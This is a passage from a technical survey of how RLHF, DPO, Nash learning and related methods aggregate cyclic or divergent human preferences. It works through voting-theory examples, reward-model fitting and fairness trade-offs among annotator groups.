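The resulting language model may still serve people well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* compares the average usefulness that reinforcement learning from human feedback achieves with the best achievable value. If the training answers have the same distribution as the outputs of the model before this training, the result can be nearly as useful as possible. A mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A method can do well on average usefulness and poorly on majority agreement, or the reverse. In the colour example, red might well be the more useful choice on average if the two people who rank blue last dislike it intensely.

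### From scores to a language model

The next stage of training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. For a penalty weight τ on moving away from the reference model, the best policy π (the language model's distribution over answers) has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Dividing by a small τ magnifies the gaps between rewards. The table shows the best policy for the 45/30/25 population if the reference model produces A, B and C equally often.

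| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With τ at 0.02, the language model almost always writes A, although 55% of annotators prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues point out that a fully optimised model tends to collapse to one response like this whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. When there is a Condorcet winner, the model may collapse to a different response, as in the colour example.

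For the equal cycle, exact data would give tied rewards and leave the reference model unchanged, but real data would not produce an exact tie. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, chance alone typically separates two fitted scores by about 0.05. If τ is 0.01, that gap makes one answer about 150 times as likely as the other. This apparent strong preference would come entirely from sampling noise.

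Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model should reflect the division of opinion instead of picking a winner. If three of five people prefer one response and two prefer another, they would have the model write the first 60% of the time. For larger sets of responses, they divide the annotators into groups that each fit a Bradley–Terry model and average the groups' distributions. With strict rankers, this gives each answer the share of people who rank it first, which is 45%, 30% and 25% in the running example. The fitted rewards at τ = 1 give 40%, 35% and 25%, which is fairly close, but Xiao and colleagues prove that the standard procedure does not produce the averaged distribution in general.

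The suggested remedy replaces the pooled probability for each pair with one answer's share of first choices divided by the pair's combined share. For A against C, the new target is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25) = 0.64. A single set of scores can fit all these targets, so the misfit disappears. But the targets still favour A over C even though most annotators prefer C. Computing them also requires knowing how many people rank each answer first, which isolated comparisons do not show.

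Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It doesn't avoid the problem, because it applies the Bradley–Terry likelihood to an implicit reward:

r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

DPO's implicit reward is also one number per answer, so the differences around any loop add up to zero. If the language model is flexible enough, the best implicit rewards equal the fitted scores above, up to a constant, and the resulting policy is the same too. For this reason, Dong and colleagues extend their analysis of reward models to DPO.

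Missing pairs can therefore have large effects under either method. In the equal cycle without comparisons of A with C, the fitted reward for A is log 2 higher than for B, and the reward for B is log 2 higher than for C. At τ = 0.1, a language model that started with equal probabilities would end up writing A about 1,000 times as often as B and about a million times as often as C, even though two thirds of the annotators prefer C to A.

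### When the score depends on features

The Borda result assumes that the model can score each answer independently of the others. A real reward model computes scores from features, and must also score answers that nobody has compared. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, a linear reward, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. They assume that each annotator also ranks answers by a linear score, with personal weights.

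The fitted reward can be tested against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fitted reward produces that ranking. When scores are unrestricted, pairs are sampled evenly, and every annotator has a strict ranking, the fitted reward always satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who ranks B above a third answer also ranks A above it, so A has the higher Borda score.

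Linear rewards can violate both requirements, even if every annotator judges every pair. In an example from Ge and colleagues, three answers have two features each, with a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Suppose 60% of annotators add the two features, which gives the ranking abc. The other 40% dislike the first feature and ignore the second, which gives cba.

Each pair splits 60 to 40, so the best scores are equally spaced. The reward gap between a and b is the weight on the first feature, and the gap between b and c is the sum of both weights. These gaps are equal only if the weight on the second feature is zero.

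Now suppose each answer has a near-copy, with the copy of c at (−ε, 2ε) for some tiny ε. Everyone prefers this copy to c, because the 60% gain 2ε and lose only ε, and the 40% want less of the first feature. But the fitted reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it scores the copy below c. This error adds almost nothing to the loss because the two answers are so similar. The example contains no cycle, since the 60% decide every pair.

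Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure affects a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. They then try penalising the reward only when it disagrees with a majority. This achieves majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule based only on which option the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality.

Ge and colleagues' own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both. It considers only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that such a reward can put first, it chooses the one that beats the most rivals, then fills the remaining positions the same way. The ranking can be computed with a series of small linear programs. However, the rule does not resolve a three-way cycle, because each answer in the cycle beats one rival, so the answers tie, and the rule breaks ties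 arbitrarily. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing methods.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing linear rewards with a richer model is not enough to avoid the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers on which the best fit violates both requirements. They prove a similar result on Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width and bounded parameters. The polynomial construction needs more answers as the degree grows, with 8 for degree 2 and 14 for degree 3. This makes sense because a model with enough freedom could give every answer its own score, and unrestricted scores respect unanimous preferences.

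Hollender and Kraiczy find that choosing the compared pairs carefully can help. They describe a reward model as having a limited budget for fitting comparisons, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve very different answers. If the compared pairs differ in every direction of the feature space equally often and by the same distance, the budget is spread evenly across directions. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward fitted to such data is Pareto optimal, even for pairs that were not in the data, though it can still violate majority consistency.

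No existing dataset is this uniform, so the result is more a reason to study how developers select and weight comparisons than a method to follow. It also matters most when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, and a handful of principles will often agree on a pair, which a large group of annotators rarely does.

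### Whether richer representations help

Modern reward models compute scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a prompt and an answer. If two answers have the same embedding, they must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues ask how the embedding's level of detail affects the fit.

Let p_φ(X,Y) be the average pooled probability over all pairs that the embedding φ cannot tell apart from X and Y. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities:

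excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(X) − r(Y)))

The first part, called embedding loss, is the information that the embedding discards. The second part, the agreement cost, arises because no single score can reproduce the probabilities that remain.

The equal cycle illustrates the split. Suppose A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. Averaging over the two makes every probability one half, so the cycle disappears and the agreement cost is zero. The entire excess loss of 0.057 nats is then embedding loss. An embedding with both features distinguishes all three answers. This removes the embedding loss, but the cycle reappears and raises the agreement cost to 0.057 nats, so the total excess loss is unchanged.

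The cycle sum gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. Suppose the three pairs in a loop are equally common and have a cycle sum of C. A reward's log-odds sum to zero around the loop, so its errors sum to C, and their average square is at least C²/9. If κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs, the average loss is at least κC²/18. For the equal cycle this gives 0.053, close to the true cost of 0.057. Dong and colleagues average the same quantity over randomly drawn triples to get a bound for a whole set of answers. They also restate the bound in terms of how often a triple forms a cycle whose majorities all exceed one half by some margin.

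The bound applies only to rewards whose predictions are no further from 0.5 than the corresponding p_φ. Dong and colleagues call this a mild condition, but the best fit to the 45/30/25 population doesn't meet it. The pooled probability for A against C is 0.45, so the prediction would have to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, but the fitted value is 0.62.

Their experiments measured both parts of the loss as the embedding grew. In the synthetic data, each type of annotator followed a Bradley–Terry model whose scores combined a shared ranking, a cyclic component that differed between types, and noise. The embedding was a random binary code, of which the reward model could use the first d digits. The real data came from three sources:

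- Jester, in which people rate jokes on a continuous scale
- Sushi, in which people rank types of sushi
- MT-Bench, in which people compare language models' answers in conversations of several turns

Dong and colleagues used two pretrained sentence encoders. In all four datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding became more detailed. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size.

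As with ranked ballots, individual inconsistency cannot explain the agreement cost in the Jester and Sushi data. But the 55/25/20 population has transitive majorities and still has a higher agreement cost than the equal cycle, so a rising agreement cost does not show that majority preferences over jokes or sushi are cyclic.

The intermediate minimum also needs a different explanation from the one Dong and colleagues give. If a larger embedding keeps everything in the smaller one, as in the synthetic experiment, the final layer can ignore the additional features, so the smallest achievable total loss on the same comparisons cannot rise. For the reward models, the increase may come from incomplete fitting, since Dong and colleagues found the scores by gradient descent. For DPO, they evaluated a fixed language model and averaged its implicit rewards over answers with the same embedding, so nothing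 adapted to the additional detail. A larger embedding can still perform worse on new data because of overfitting, but that problem is separate from cycles.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new comparisons from the improved language model and train again. If the preferences are cyclic, repeating this process may never settle on one answer. Suppose the population is the equal cycle, and a language model writes B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. The reward model ranks A first because A beats B, the most common answer, and training makes A more common. Once A dominates, most comparisons involve A, so C gets the highest reward because it beats A. Once C dominates, B gets the highest reward, and training makes B common again.

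Dong and colleagues analyse a version of this process in which each round also updates the embedding and multiplies an answer's frequency by exp(βr), for some positive β. They prove that the process can stop only when all answers still in use have the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. Nothing guarantees that the embedding error or the frequency of cycles will fall from one round to the next. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the embedding error and the total excess loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose for some embedding sizes and fell for others.

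## Methods that keep the cycle or separate the annotators

A developer who does not want a single score to overrule a pooled majority has two main alternatives. One is to model the pooled probability for each pair of answers directly, which keeps any cycles. The developer must then decide what a language model should write when no answer beats all the others. The other is to model each type of annotator separately, since each type can be consistent even when the pool is not.

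### Scoring pairs instead of answers

The simplest direct model is a network that reads a prompt and two answers together and predicts which answer annotators will prefer. It can represent any cycle, because its prediction for A against C does not depend on its predictions for A against B and B against C. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions instead of 100 scores, and swapping the order of two answers can change the prediction.

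Their general preference model avoids both problems by giving each answer a vector instead of a score. In the smallest version, X has the coordinates (x₁, x₂), Y has (y₁, y₂), and the log-odds that X beats Y are

s(X,Y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

The formula is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping X and Y reverses its sign, so p(X,Y) and p(Y,X) always add up to one. If every answer has the same second coordinate c, the formula becomes c(x₁ − y₁), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

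s(X,Y) is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from X to Y, so X beats Y when Y lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from X. Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle represents the equal cycle. The sine of 120° is 0.87, and multiplying it by a scale of 0.80 gives log-odds of 0.69, or a probability of 2/3, at every step. Bradley–Terry vectors cannot represent a cycle because they all lie on one side of the origin, and the vectors in a cycle must surround it.

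Larger versions sum several such terms, each with its own two coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that with 2k coordinates the model can reproduce any set of log-odds among k answers. They report near-perfect accuracy on a dataset of cyclic preferences, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the terms separate during training, so a language model receives feedback on each one instead of only on their sum.

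### Separating scores from cycles

Two coordinates cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three answers in a cycle. The fourth answer could beat A, B and C only if they all lay within the same half-turn, but they surround the origin. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that four or more coordinates can represent some cycles with such a winner, but that for any fixed number of coordinates there is a cycle to which no such winner can be added.

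Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

log-odds of X over Y = r(X) − r(Y) + s(X,Y)

A high enough score lets the fourth answer beat the others without disturbing their cycle. For the 45/30/25 population, the cyclic part adds 0.72 to the log-odds of each step, as in Singh and Davidov's split. Three vectors of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle, can produce this part. Without the scores, two-coordinate vectors of equal length could not match this population exactly, because the largest of their three log-odds cannot exceed the sum of the other two. Here the largest is 1.10, and the other two, 0.85 and 0.20, add up to 1.05.

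Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model typically has to pick the best of four answers. The table shows the average accuracy of the best version of each kind.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
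| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid's lead is about one percentage point. Removing one of its three design features changed the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, so a lead of this size may depend on details of the implementation. Huang and colleagues put particular weight on a category of questions with several correct answers. The hybrid leads the best general preference model there by a single question, which is worth 0.98 points.

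Their synthetic test addresses cycles more directly. For prompts with four answers each, they constructed preferences in which three answers formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The hybrid learned the dominant answer sooner than a general preference model with four coordinates did, and its final accuracy was higher. A general preference model with two coordinates never learned the cycle.

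The hybrid's score and cyclic part are cleanly separated only if the vectors average zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some of the overall ranking. A developer therefore can't treat the score as the consensus and the cyclic part as disagreement.

They also used the models to train language models over several rounds, with GPT models as judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rate was 40.9% with Bradley–Terry feedback, 42.1% with the general preference model and 46.8% with the hybrid. But the hybrid run also used a different training schedule, which emphasised the scores at first and phased in the cyclic part. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where they tried the same hybrid with and without this schedule, the schedule accounted for 1.75 points of the hybrid's 44.75%. None of these benchmarks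 measures whether the cycles in the model match real disagreement among people.

### A mixture that no answer beats

A model can predict every pair correctly and still leave open which answer to give. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, treats this choice as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each tries to write the answer that annotators would prefer. If p(π,π′) is the probability that an answer drawn from π beats one drawn from π′, the aim is to find

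max over π of min over π′ of p(π,π′)

Either player can copy the other and win half the time, so the value of the game is one half. Its solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a distribution over answers that no answer beats more than half the time. (In practice, the objective also penalises both models for moving away from a reference model.)

In a cycle of three, each answer's weight in this distribution is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the 45/30/25 population, B beats C 0.75 to 0.25, a margin of 0.50, so A gets 50%. C beats A by 0.10, so B gets 10%, and A beats B by 0.40, so C gets 40%. The table shows how the mixture does against each possible rival.

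| Rival | When the mixture writes A | When it writes B | When it writes C | Mixture's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.250 | 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.220 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.350 | 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.050 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.100 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.500 |

No single answer beats the mixture, so no other mixture does either.

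Voting theorists had already studied this solution under the name of maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning produces a maximal lottery if annotators who have no preference choose at random. Annotators who instead pick whichever answer comes first would break this condition, unless developers randomise the order.

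Maximal lotteries also handle near-duplicates well. Earlier, adding a reworded copy of C moved B to the top of the Borda order. In the maximal lottery, A stays at 50% and B at 10%, and the two versions of C split the remaining 40%.

The solution can be a single answer rather than a mixture even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, the solution is a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The solution is always to write the fourth, because any mixture that included another answer would lose to it. Without a Condorcet winner, the solution must include at least three answers. If it had only two, one would beat the other and so would also beat the mixture.

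*Jackpot!* tested the theory by training copies of Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. In the earlier example where three people in five rank blue first, standard training with a reward model produced red almost every time, and a Nash method produced blue. When the preferences formed an equal cycle, the Nash method produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on green by chance. The test used only three one-word answers with known probabilities, so it confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how well the method works on long answers.

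Reaching the equilibrium can be difficult because each player is learning against an opponent that keeps changing. Training can fail, for example, by rotating from A to C to B, as in the previous section. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average of the models from all T rounds of their method approaches the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/√T. That guarantee does not cover the final model, which is the one a developer would normally use. Some other Nash methods do guarantee that the final model converges.

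### Randomising as a choice about fairness

When no answer beats all the others, choosing at random is a less neutral way to respect everyone's preferences than it can seem. Nobody asked the annotators whether they wanted a lottery, and the 50/10/40 mixture does not treat the three groups alike.

| Group | Share of annotators | Gets its first choice | Gets its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 45% | 50% | 40% |
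| BCA | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| CAB | 25% | 40% | 10% |

The smallest group, CAB, gets its last choice least often. The BCA group is larger but gets its first choice only a quarter as often as CAB does. Overall, 35.5% of people get their first choice and the same share get their last. If the language model always wrote A, 45% would get their first choice and only 30% their last. The lottery's advantage is that no alternative can win a majority against it, whereas 55% of people prefer C to A.

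Sprumont pointed out that for the equal cycle, a rule that treats all voters and all options alike must randomise. The 45/30/25 population lacks that symmetry, so a fair developer could also choose A every time, as the Borda score does. A developer who chooses the lottery instead cares more about not losing to a majority than about how many people get their first choice.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use a different standard of fairness, which is that an answer should appear roughly as often as people rank it first. They prove that no rule can guarantee every group some fraction of its share and also always choose a Condorcet winner. If people split 51% to 49% between two answers, for example, always choosing the Condorcet winner means the 49% never get theirs.

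Pooled comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first, though they don't generally determine the share itself. If only 45% prefer A to C, at most 45% can rank A first. Kim and colleagues take the lowest such limit for each answer and make the answer's probability proportional to it. In the running example, the limits for A, B and C are 45%, 30% and 25%. They add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares, and the rule gives the answers those probabilities. Nash learning gives them 50%, 10% and 40% from the same comparisons.

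With more options, the limits are much looser. In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the limits averaged 19% per film and summed to nearly four times the true total of 100%. The rule still gave every film at least 49% of its share of first choices. Both Nash learning and a single reward gave zero probability to some films that had supporters.

The win rate against a film chosen at random fell to 60%, from 77% for Nash learning and 78% for a single reward. This measure favours the single reward by construction, because an option's win rate against a random one rises and falls with its Borda score. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether Nash learning or a single reward served the raters better. Nash learning was harder to manipulate, however. A group that misreported its preferences gained an average of 1.2 percentage points for its favourite film under Nash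 learning, compared with 6.1 points under a single reward.

Kim and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences among ten colours. Their rule gave every colour at least 9% of its proportional share, while direct preference optimisation gave at least one colour almost nothing. However, their rule had a lower win rate against the original model, 62% compared with 86% for direct preference optimisation. On a general set of instructions, with preferences based on the reader's level of expertise, the two methods had win rates of 76% and 77%.

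The Nash lottery can also change abruptly. If the shares are 49.9% ABC, 30% BCA and 20.1% CAB, the lottery gives A about 60% and C 40%. If the ABC group grows to 50.1%, A becomes a Condorcet winner and gets 100%. No real panel of annotators could measure the shares precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

### Answering in two steps

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids the lottery by letting the players move in turn. A Leader writes an answer, and a Follower reads it and writes one that annotators should prefer. Because the Follower will respond, the Leader chooses the answer that does best against its strongest rival.

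In the 45/30/25 population, A wins 45% of comparisons against its strongest rival, while B wins 30% against its strongest rival and C wins 25% against its own. The Leader therefore always writes A, and the Follower always replies with C. If the Follower is then asked to improve on C, it writes B, and if asked to improve on B, it returns to A.

The method can be useful when a person can reject an answer and ask for another. The first three answers are A, C and B, so 70% of people see their favourite within two attempts and everyone does within three. With independent draws from the Nash mixture, only 55% would see it within two attempts and 67% within three. Much of this advantage comes from never repeating an answer, and a developer could also prevent repeats when sampling from the Nash mixture. A person who reads only the first answer sees A.

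Pásztor and colleagues compared the method with Nash learning and RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a model with half a billion parameters for 1,000 steps, using preferences estimated from 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. The table gives the average probability, under these preferences, that the method in each row beats the one in each column.

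| Method | Original model | RLOO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.593 | – | 0.393 |
| Nash learning | 0.721 | 0.607 | – |
| Stackelberg, Leader | 0.734 | 0.613 | 0.503 |
| Stackelberg, Follower | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.594 |

The Leader and Nash learning are practically tied. The Follower does better, but it is given a first draft to revise. Its revisions of the Leader's answers won about 60% of the time, while the Nash model's revisions of its own answers won 49% and RLOO's won 40%, so a second attempt is not enough by itself.

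In a larger experiment, the judge preferred the Follower's answers to the Leader's, even though the Follower obeyed fewer instructions. Training an eight-billion-parameter model raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9% to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. On a test of whether answers obey checkable instructions, the model scored 67% before training, compared with 72% for the Leader and 62% for the Follower.

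### Modelling each type of annotator

All these methods take the pooled probabilities as given. The second approach is to try to undo the pooling with a mixture of reward models, which gives each type of annotator its own scores and its own share of the mixture. With three types, the mixture can match the 45/30/25 probabilities as closely as desired. Each reward model is transitive, so this removes the apparent inconsistency.

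A mixture of this kind cannot fit every loop. If each option is preferred to the next with probability 0.9, the loop violates the triangle inequality, so no mixture of consistent types can reproduce it when each type judges the same share of every pair. The poor fit gives a developer reason to check whether annotators were assigned unevenly across pairs or whether some individuals have cyclic preferences. A general preference model can fit that loop as easily as any other, so its fit would not prompt a developer to check for either problem.

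Developers seldom know which type an annotator belongs to, so they have to estimate the types from the choices. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do this with a method called expectation–maximisation. It starts with K copies of a language model and equal shares, then alternates between two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given all of that annotator's choices and the current models.
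2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities, and retrain each type's model on everyone's choices, weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

Suppose the current estimates are the three types in the running example, each with 10% errors, and an annotator has picked A over B and B over C. An annotator of the ABC type would make both picks with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one of either other type with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Multiplying these by each type's share and rescaling gives probabilities of 88% for ABC, 7% for BCA and 5% for CAB. The annotator's choices therefore count mostly, but not entirely, towards the ABC model. Choices on other prompts contribute in the same way, so no annotator has to judge a complete triple.

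### Why pairs may not identify the types

The first step of this method relies on knowing which choices came from the same person. Without that information, very different populations can look identical. Suppose three answers are short, medium and long, with lengths coded as −1, 0 and 1, and an annotator's score for an answer is β times its length. Consider two populations:

- Half the annotators have β = 2 and strongly prefer longer answers. The other half have β = −2 and strongly prefer shorter ones.
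- Every annotator has β = 0 and picks at random.

In both populations, the pooled probability is one half for every pair. Chidambaram and colleagues use the same cancellation between β and −β to prove that one comparison per annotator cannot identify the distribution of preferences, however many annotators there are. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a closely related ambiguity, in which a split may reflect lasting differences between people, ties that a forced choice hides, or both.

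Asking each annotator to pick the best of all three answers distinguishes the two populations. Opposite tastes in the first population cancel out on every pair, but the people who hold them agree that the medium answer is not the best. With the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options, the first population picks the short answer 44% of the time, the medium one 12% and the long one 44%, while the second picks each answer a third of the time.

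When annotators strictly rank three answers, this extra question is enough to determine the share with each ranking. Anyone who prefers A to B but does not put A first must have the ranking CAB, so the share of CAB is p(A,B) minus the share who pick A from all three. In the running example, this is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The same subtraction gives the shares of the other five rankings. The extra question also distinguishes Sprumont's two tied populations, because nobody picks B in the one split between ABC and CBA, and nobody picks C in the one split between ACB and BCA.

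Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics result to show that, more generally, one choice per person among three answers is enough if there are infinitely many people. The result assumes that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features and that the answers vary enough in those features. A real project would also have to choose the right features and find enough annotators.

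Knowing who made each choice helps too. Suppose every annotator in the length example compares a short answer with a medium one on two similar prompts. The probability that an annotator favours the same length both times is 0.79 in the first population and 0.50 in the second. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that a limited number of paired comparisons per person may still not determine the full distribution, although their proof covers only one comparison per person. The problem is much less severe when annotators fall into a few clearly different types and each annotator makes many choices.

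### One answer for several types

Knowing the annotator types perfectly does not determine what a single language model should write. Suppose a developer knows that 45% of annotators rank the responses ABC, 30% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB, and that everyone values their first choice at 2 points, their second at 1 and their last at 0. Four reasonable rules for choosing what the model writes each give a different answer.

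| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| In proportion to first choices | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Chidambaram and colleagues use the last rule to combine their separate models, but the version here omits their penalty for moving away from a reference model. A group's regret is the difference between its score under its own best model and its score under the shared one. A shared model that writes each answer a third of the time gives every group 1 point and a regret of 1. The three groups' points always add up to 3, so no other mixture can give the worst-off group more than 1 point. The rule ignores group size, so it would give the same result if the CAB group made up only 1% of annotators. This protects small minorities, but it also means the outcome can change for everyone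 if a method splits one group into two or mistakes a few careless annotators for a separate group.

Shirali and colleagues favour choosing the option with the highest average score across annotator types, and find that even a little information about the annotators can improve greatly on anonymous comparisons. But which option wins depends on how strongly each group feels. If the BCA group minded getting A ten times as much as the others minded their last choices, A would no longer come first.

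Personalised models avoid this choice when only one person reads the answer. If the system can tell which type a user belongs to, it can give A to the first group, B to the second and C to the third, so everyone gets their first choice. It has to learn the type from evidence such as a few comparisons or earlier conversations, and a wrong guess may give the user their last choice. Personalisation also doesn't help when people have to share an answer, as with a summary of a group's views or a rule about which requests to refuse.
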